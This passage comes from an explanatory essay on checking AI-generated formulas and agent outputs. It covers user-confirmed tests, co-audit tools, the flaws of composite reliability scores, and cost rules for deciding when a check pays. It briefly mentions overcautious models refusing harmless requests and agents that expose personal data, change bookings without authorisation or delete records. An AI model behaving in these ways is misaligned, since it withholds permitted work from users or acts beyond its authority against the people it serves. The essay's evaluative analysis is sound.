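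Contradictions give the user a reason to look closer, but a fluent wrong answer may not contain any. A tool can make contradictions more likely by generating several answers. Bappy and colleagues cite an experiment in which showing people several outputs that could disagree reduced over-reliance and improved their understanding. The user then has to find out which output is right, and an error that all the outputs share goes unnoticed, as it does when agreement serves as a confidence score.

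General warnings take less work to provide. Bappy and colleagues also describe an experiment by Serafini and colleagues, who altered ChatGPT's replies to include insecure code. Developers often trusted these suggestions, such as an outdated method of protecting passwords, but security prompts and guidelines reduced their use of insecure code. This shows an effect on wrong outputs, but a warning beside every output doesn't identify which ones are wrong.

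Some of the engineers whom Bappy and colleagues interviewed made a habit of asking the assistant, once the code worked, whether any security concerns remained. This takes one more prompt and some reading, and the researchers report that such strategies worked when people used them. However, a model may miss a flaw in its own code, so a reply that lists no concerns is weak evidence that the code is safe.

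### Tests that the user confirms

Many users who can't judge a formula can say what result it should give for a specific input. A tool can therefore generate several candidate formulas, find an input for which they give different results, and prompt the user for the right one. For the invoices, it might show an undisputed invoice of 200 that is exactly 30 days late and have the user decide whether it should count. If the user says no, the tool discards every formula with `>=`. It can then show an invoice with a blank in the "disputed" column.

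Fakhoury and colleagues tested this approach in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024). In a study with 15 programmers, those who used the tests were significantly more likely to judge generated code correctly, and they reported less mental effort. This is better evidence of appropriate reliance than a higher acceptance rate, because correct judgements include rejecting bad code as well as accepting good code. But the sample was small, and an overall share of correct judgements may not show which kind of mistake became less common.

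In a separate evaluation on two sets of Python problems, the approach raised pass@1 by an average of 46 percentage points within five questions. The simulated user in that evaluation always answered correctly. A real person may misread a question or not have decided what they want, and a mistaken answer would make the tool discard the correct formulas.

The method also depends on the tool asking about the right cases. If every candidate uses `>=`, they all give the same result for the invoice at 30 days, so a search for differences between them will never turn up that case. A tool that also tests values on either side of each threshold would find it. The user has to answer a few short questions per output, and the confirmed examples remain as tests for when somebody next changes the formula.

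### Double-checking a spreadsheet

Gordon and colleagues (2023) use the term "co-audit" for tools that help people double-check generated content, with spreadsheets as their main example. Their paper, *Co-audit*, proposes design principles for such tools and questions for further research. It argues for building these tools but does not test whether they make users less likely to accept wrong formulas.

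One way to make a formula easier to check is to split it into columns that show each step. For the original faulty invoice formula, the result would look like this:

| Row | Amount | Days late | Disputed | Late enough? | Undisputed? | Amount counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 45 | No | Yes | Yes | 100 |
| 3 | 200 | 30 | No | Yes | Yes | 200 |
| 4 | 300 | 10 | No | No | Yes | 0 |
| 5 | 400 | 60 | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |
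| 6 | 500 | 31 | (blank) | Yes | Yes | 500 |

Without knowing SUMIFS, a user can see from row 3 that the formula counts an invoice at exactly 30 days, and from row 6 how it treats a blank. These columns come from running the formula, so unlike a written explanation, they can't show a condition that the formula doesn't contain.

At two seconds a row, the method takes ten seconds for five rows but nearly three hours for 5,000. A tool could save time by grouping the rows that the formula treats the same way and showing one example from each group. In the invoice sheet, rows 2, 3 and 6 would form one group because the formula counts all three. If the tool chose row 2 as the example, the user would see an invoice 45 days late, agree that it belongs in the total, and accept the wrong formula. To prevent this, the tool would need to show the cases closest to each threshold, which in this sheet means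 the invoice at 30 days.

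## Can the dimensions be combined into one judgement?

Even with a tool's help, the user has to decide whether to accept, check or discard a formula. Thorne suggests that the framework's dimensions could be combined into a number for the risk or trustworthiness of a particular formula. The calculation would weigh the likelihood of problems such as hallucination against controls such as planning and verification.

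Combining the dimensions into one score would require putting them all on the same scale and deciding how much each counts. This is difficult because a strength in one dimension may not make up for a weakness in another. For example, a clear explanation of a faulty invoice formula doesn't reduce the £200 error in its total. Someone would also have to decide how to act on the score, since a score of 0.8 doesn't show whether the formula needs checking.

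### An average of three dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues calculate a score of this kind for agents:

overall reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

Consistency here covers the steps taken and the cost of repeated runs as well as the results, and predictability is 1 minus the Brier score. Two very different agents can get the same score:

| Agent | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall |
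|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

A firm that sends the same request every month under stable conditions might prefer A, while a firm whose customers type their own requests would probably do better with B.

Like outcome consistency, the overall score means little without an accuracy figure. Suppose an agent solves the same 5% of tasks every time, takes the same steps at the same cost, performs equally well under every change, and states 5% confidence in each answer. It would score about 0.98. Rabanser and colleagues describe equal weights as a default and advise users to look at the individual measures relevant to their purpose.

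### What an average hides

Rabanser and colleagues measure safety but leave it out of the overall score. An agent violates a safety constraint if, for example, it exposes personal data or changes a booking without authorisation. Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations

Suppose agent A wrongly deletes a firm's records in one task out of 100. Its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. If safety were a fourth equal part of the overall score, the agent's score would rise from 0.80 to 0.85. To avoid hiding rare but severe failures, the researchers use hard constraints to address any decline in safety.

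The safety score is itself an average, so it has a similar weakness. An agent that commits a minor violation in four out of 100 tasks also scores 0.99, because one severe violation counts as much as four minor ones on its scale. Pan and colleagues propose the same product of probability and average severity as a simple measure of risk, but warn that a few agent failures are catastrophic while most are harmless.

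Changing the weights can't solve the problem. Lonkar (2026) proves this in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* for any weighted average in which every dimension has a positive weight. Suppose one invoice-reading program scores 1 for layout, 1 for text and 0 for amounts, while another scores 0.6 for all three. With equal weights, the first wins by 0.67 to 0.60, although it gets every amount wrong. Giving amounts a weight of 0.6 reverses the result, but the first program would still beat one that scored 0.3 for everything. Lonkar therefore recommends setting a separate limit for each critical type of error, and using a combined score only to rank the systems that meet them all.

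An average can also hide harm to a particular group. Suppose a formula makes the right credit decision for 98% of a firm's 900 male customers but only 70% of its 100 female customers. Its overall accuracy is 95.2%, even though it is wrong for 30% of the women.

Averaging across different kinds of bias has the same effect. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 46 tests of safety, security, privacy and fairness on 121 models. Within each fairness test, a model's best and worst categories differed by 18.4 points on average. Some of that gap is probably chance. One of the tests has 1,100 questions in 11 categories, such as age and religion. If each category had 100 questions and a model's true accuracy were 80% in all of them, chance alone would separate its best and worst scores by about 13 points.

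### Do the dimensions rise and fall together?

Averaging the dimensions would hide little if models that did well on one did well on all the others. *Position* (2024), which introduced the TrustLLM benchmark, found some support for this, as trustworthiness and general capability tended to rise together across 16 models. But some models were so cautious that they refused harmless requests.

Deniz and colleagues found a similar mixture. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together perfectly, 0 means no linear relationship, and a negative value means that one tends to fall as the other rises:

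| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Avoiding hallucinations and writing secure code | 0.73 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat safety training) and answering harmless requests | −0.39 |
| Privacy and each of the other eight dimensions | 0.13 on average, ignoring sign |

The 0.73 correlation is less useful to a buyer than it looks because the 121 models include some with fewer than a billion parameters, which do badly at almost everything. Among the 20 models with the highest overall scores, the correlation between avoiding hallucinations and writing secure code is only about 0.14. Part of this drop comes from selecting models by overall score, since a model that is weak in one area needs strengths elsewhere to make the list. But buyers usually choose from such a list. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the best code security score of the 20 and the third-worst score for hallucinations.

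The ranking of leading models depends on the weights. Deniz and colleagues tried six sets of weights for different uses. Among the top 15 models, GPT-4o came first with the weights for research and 14th with those for a coding assistant. On average, switching from one set to another reversed the order of 27% of the pairs of models. However, one of the same four models came first in 82% of 10,000 random weightings. A combined score can therefore help a buyer draw up a shortlist, but it is a poor way to choose between the models on it. The study used small versions of some commercial models, such as GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and developers have since released newer ones.

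None of these nine dimensions measures whether code is easy to maintain, and correctness is a poor substitute. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) analysed 65,663 Python programs from 73 models and found differences in quality, especially maintainability, that correctness did not capture. *Benchmarking the Titans* (Ghalandarian, Bazargani and Taromirad, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.075 between correctness and quality in 340 C# solutions. This is weaker evidence, because all four models tested had average correctness scores above 96%, which left little variation in correctness to compare with quality.

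When two dimensions are highly correlated, giving them similar weights in a combined score largely counts the same strength twice. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026), for example, two of the six dimensions had a correlation of 0.928.

### When does a check pay?

Instead of scoring a formula, the user can decide whether to check it for a particular use. The decision depends on four quantities:

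- *p* is the probability that the formula is correct.
- *L* is the cost of an error that nobody detects.
- *c* is the cost of a check.
- *d* is the share of errors that the check finds.

expected cost without a check = (1 − *p*) × *L*

expected cost with a check = *c* + (1 − *d*) × (1 − *p*) × *L*

The check pays when the loss it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost:

*d* × (1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

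Suppose a formula has a 95% chance of being right, and a £20 check finds 80% of errors. If an undetected error costs £2,000, the check prevents an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.05 × 2,000 = £80, so it is worth doing. If an undetected error costs £100, the check prevents an expected loss of only £4, so it isn't worth doing. The break-even point is an error cost of £500. The formula is equally trustworthy in both cases, so a score for the formula alone can't determine whether to check it.

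Most of the dimensions help to estimate one of the four quantities:

| Quantity | What helps to estimate it |
|---|---|
| *p* | Correctness on similar tasks, consistency, robustness and calibrated confidence |
| *d* | Whether the tests cover cases near each threshold, and whether the explanation matches the formula |
| *c* | How long the formula, its explanation and its sources take to check |
| *L* | Who will use the result, what they will do with it, and whether they can undo it |

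Transparency affects both *d* and *c*. Splitting the invoice formula into columns makes it quicker to check and the error in row 3 easier to find. An explanation that only repeats the request takes little time to read but leaves *d* near zero for that error.

Calibration matters because a false value of *p* can reverse the decision. In Siddiq and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash stated an average confidence of about 97% in its programs, but only 54% worked. If an error costs £400, a user who believed the 97% would expect the £20 check to prevent £9.60 of losses and would skip it. At the true rate of 54%, the check would prevent about £147 of losses on average.

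A user can also discard a doubtful output and ask again. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) derives a rule for someone who can run a cheap check first and then decide whether to pay for a stronger one. Suppose the cheap check gives a probability *w* that the formula is right. The stronger check costs £20 and never errs, accepting a wrong formula costs £2,000, and discarding a right one wastes £40 of work. The cheapest choice depends on *w*:

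- Above 0.99, accept the formula, because the expected loss of (1 − *w*) × 2,000 is less than £20.
- Below 0.5, discard it, because the expected waste of *w* × 40 is less than £20.
- Between the two, pay for the stronger check.

### What the rule assumes

The rule for a single check assumes that the errors the check finds cause the same average loss as those it misses. But a quick check may catch formulas that fail to run and miss wrong totals that look believable. If the missed 20% of errors cause most of the losses, *d* = 0.8 greatly overstates the check's value. Defining *d* as the share of losses that the check prevents would be more accurate.

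The rule also assumes that correcting an error costs nothing. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes the cost of redoing the task. If that cost is *F*, the check is worthwhile when *d* × (1 − *p*) × (*L* − *F*) exceeds *c*. In the £2,000 example, if redoing the task costs £200, the expected saving falls from £80 to £72, which still justifies the check.

Review can do harm too, if the reviewer changes a correct formula into a wrong one. Lonkar's version of the rule accounts for this with *r*, the probability that an output is wrong after review. Review is then worthwhile when *p* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*. If reviewers leave 2% of formulas wrong, reviewing a set of formulas of which 99% are right makes the set worse on average, even if the review is free.

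Finally, *L* has to include the loss from every use of the formula. In the example above, a £100 error does not justify a £20 check. But if someone copies the formula into twelve monthly sheets and each repeats the error, the loss is £1,200 and the expected saving is £48, so one check before copying would be worthwhile.

### Who bears the loss?

The person who decides whether to check an output may not be the one harmed by a mistake. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* therefore models the interests of the worker and the institution separately. An employee who must spend time on a check but loses nothing if the result is wrong may skip a check that the firm would want.

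The rule handles bias badly for the same reason. If the firm's credit function wrongly refuses a woman, the firm may lose £100 in profit, while she may be unable to buy what she needs. With *L* = 100, the firm would not check under this rule. It could add her loss to *L*, but somebody would have to put a price on it. The total would also not show who bears the harm, so savings for many customers could outweigh repeated harm to a few.

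A fixed requirement works better here. The firm could run the paired test on every credit formula, changing only the customer's sex, even when its own expected loss is small.

### When to use a hard limit

A hard limit should also replace the rule when a mistake would be ruinous or irreversible. Suppose an agent's error could cost £10 million, and a £20 check finds 80% of errors. If the chance of an error is one in 100,000, the check prevents an expected loss of £80 and is worth buying. If the chance is one in a million, it prevents an expected loss of only £8 and is not, but the firm could hardly ever measure the error rate well enough to know which case applies.

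Lonkar's paper shows how much evidence it would take. If *n* independent cases contain no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A hundred cases without an error show only that the error rate is probably below about 3%. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 2,995 error-free cases, and below one in a million takes about three million. Cases that resemble each other, such as invoices from one supplier, provide less evidence than their number suggests. A rule that no agent may delete records without a person's approval doesn't require an estimate of the error rate.

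For less extreme risks, Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial into regular use. These levels should be higher for an agent that acts alone. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant if someone reviews its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

Limits can also cost more than they save. A firm that required the £20 check on every formula would pay for it even where the check prevents an expected loss of only £4.
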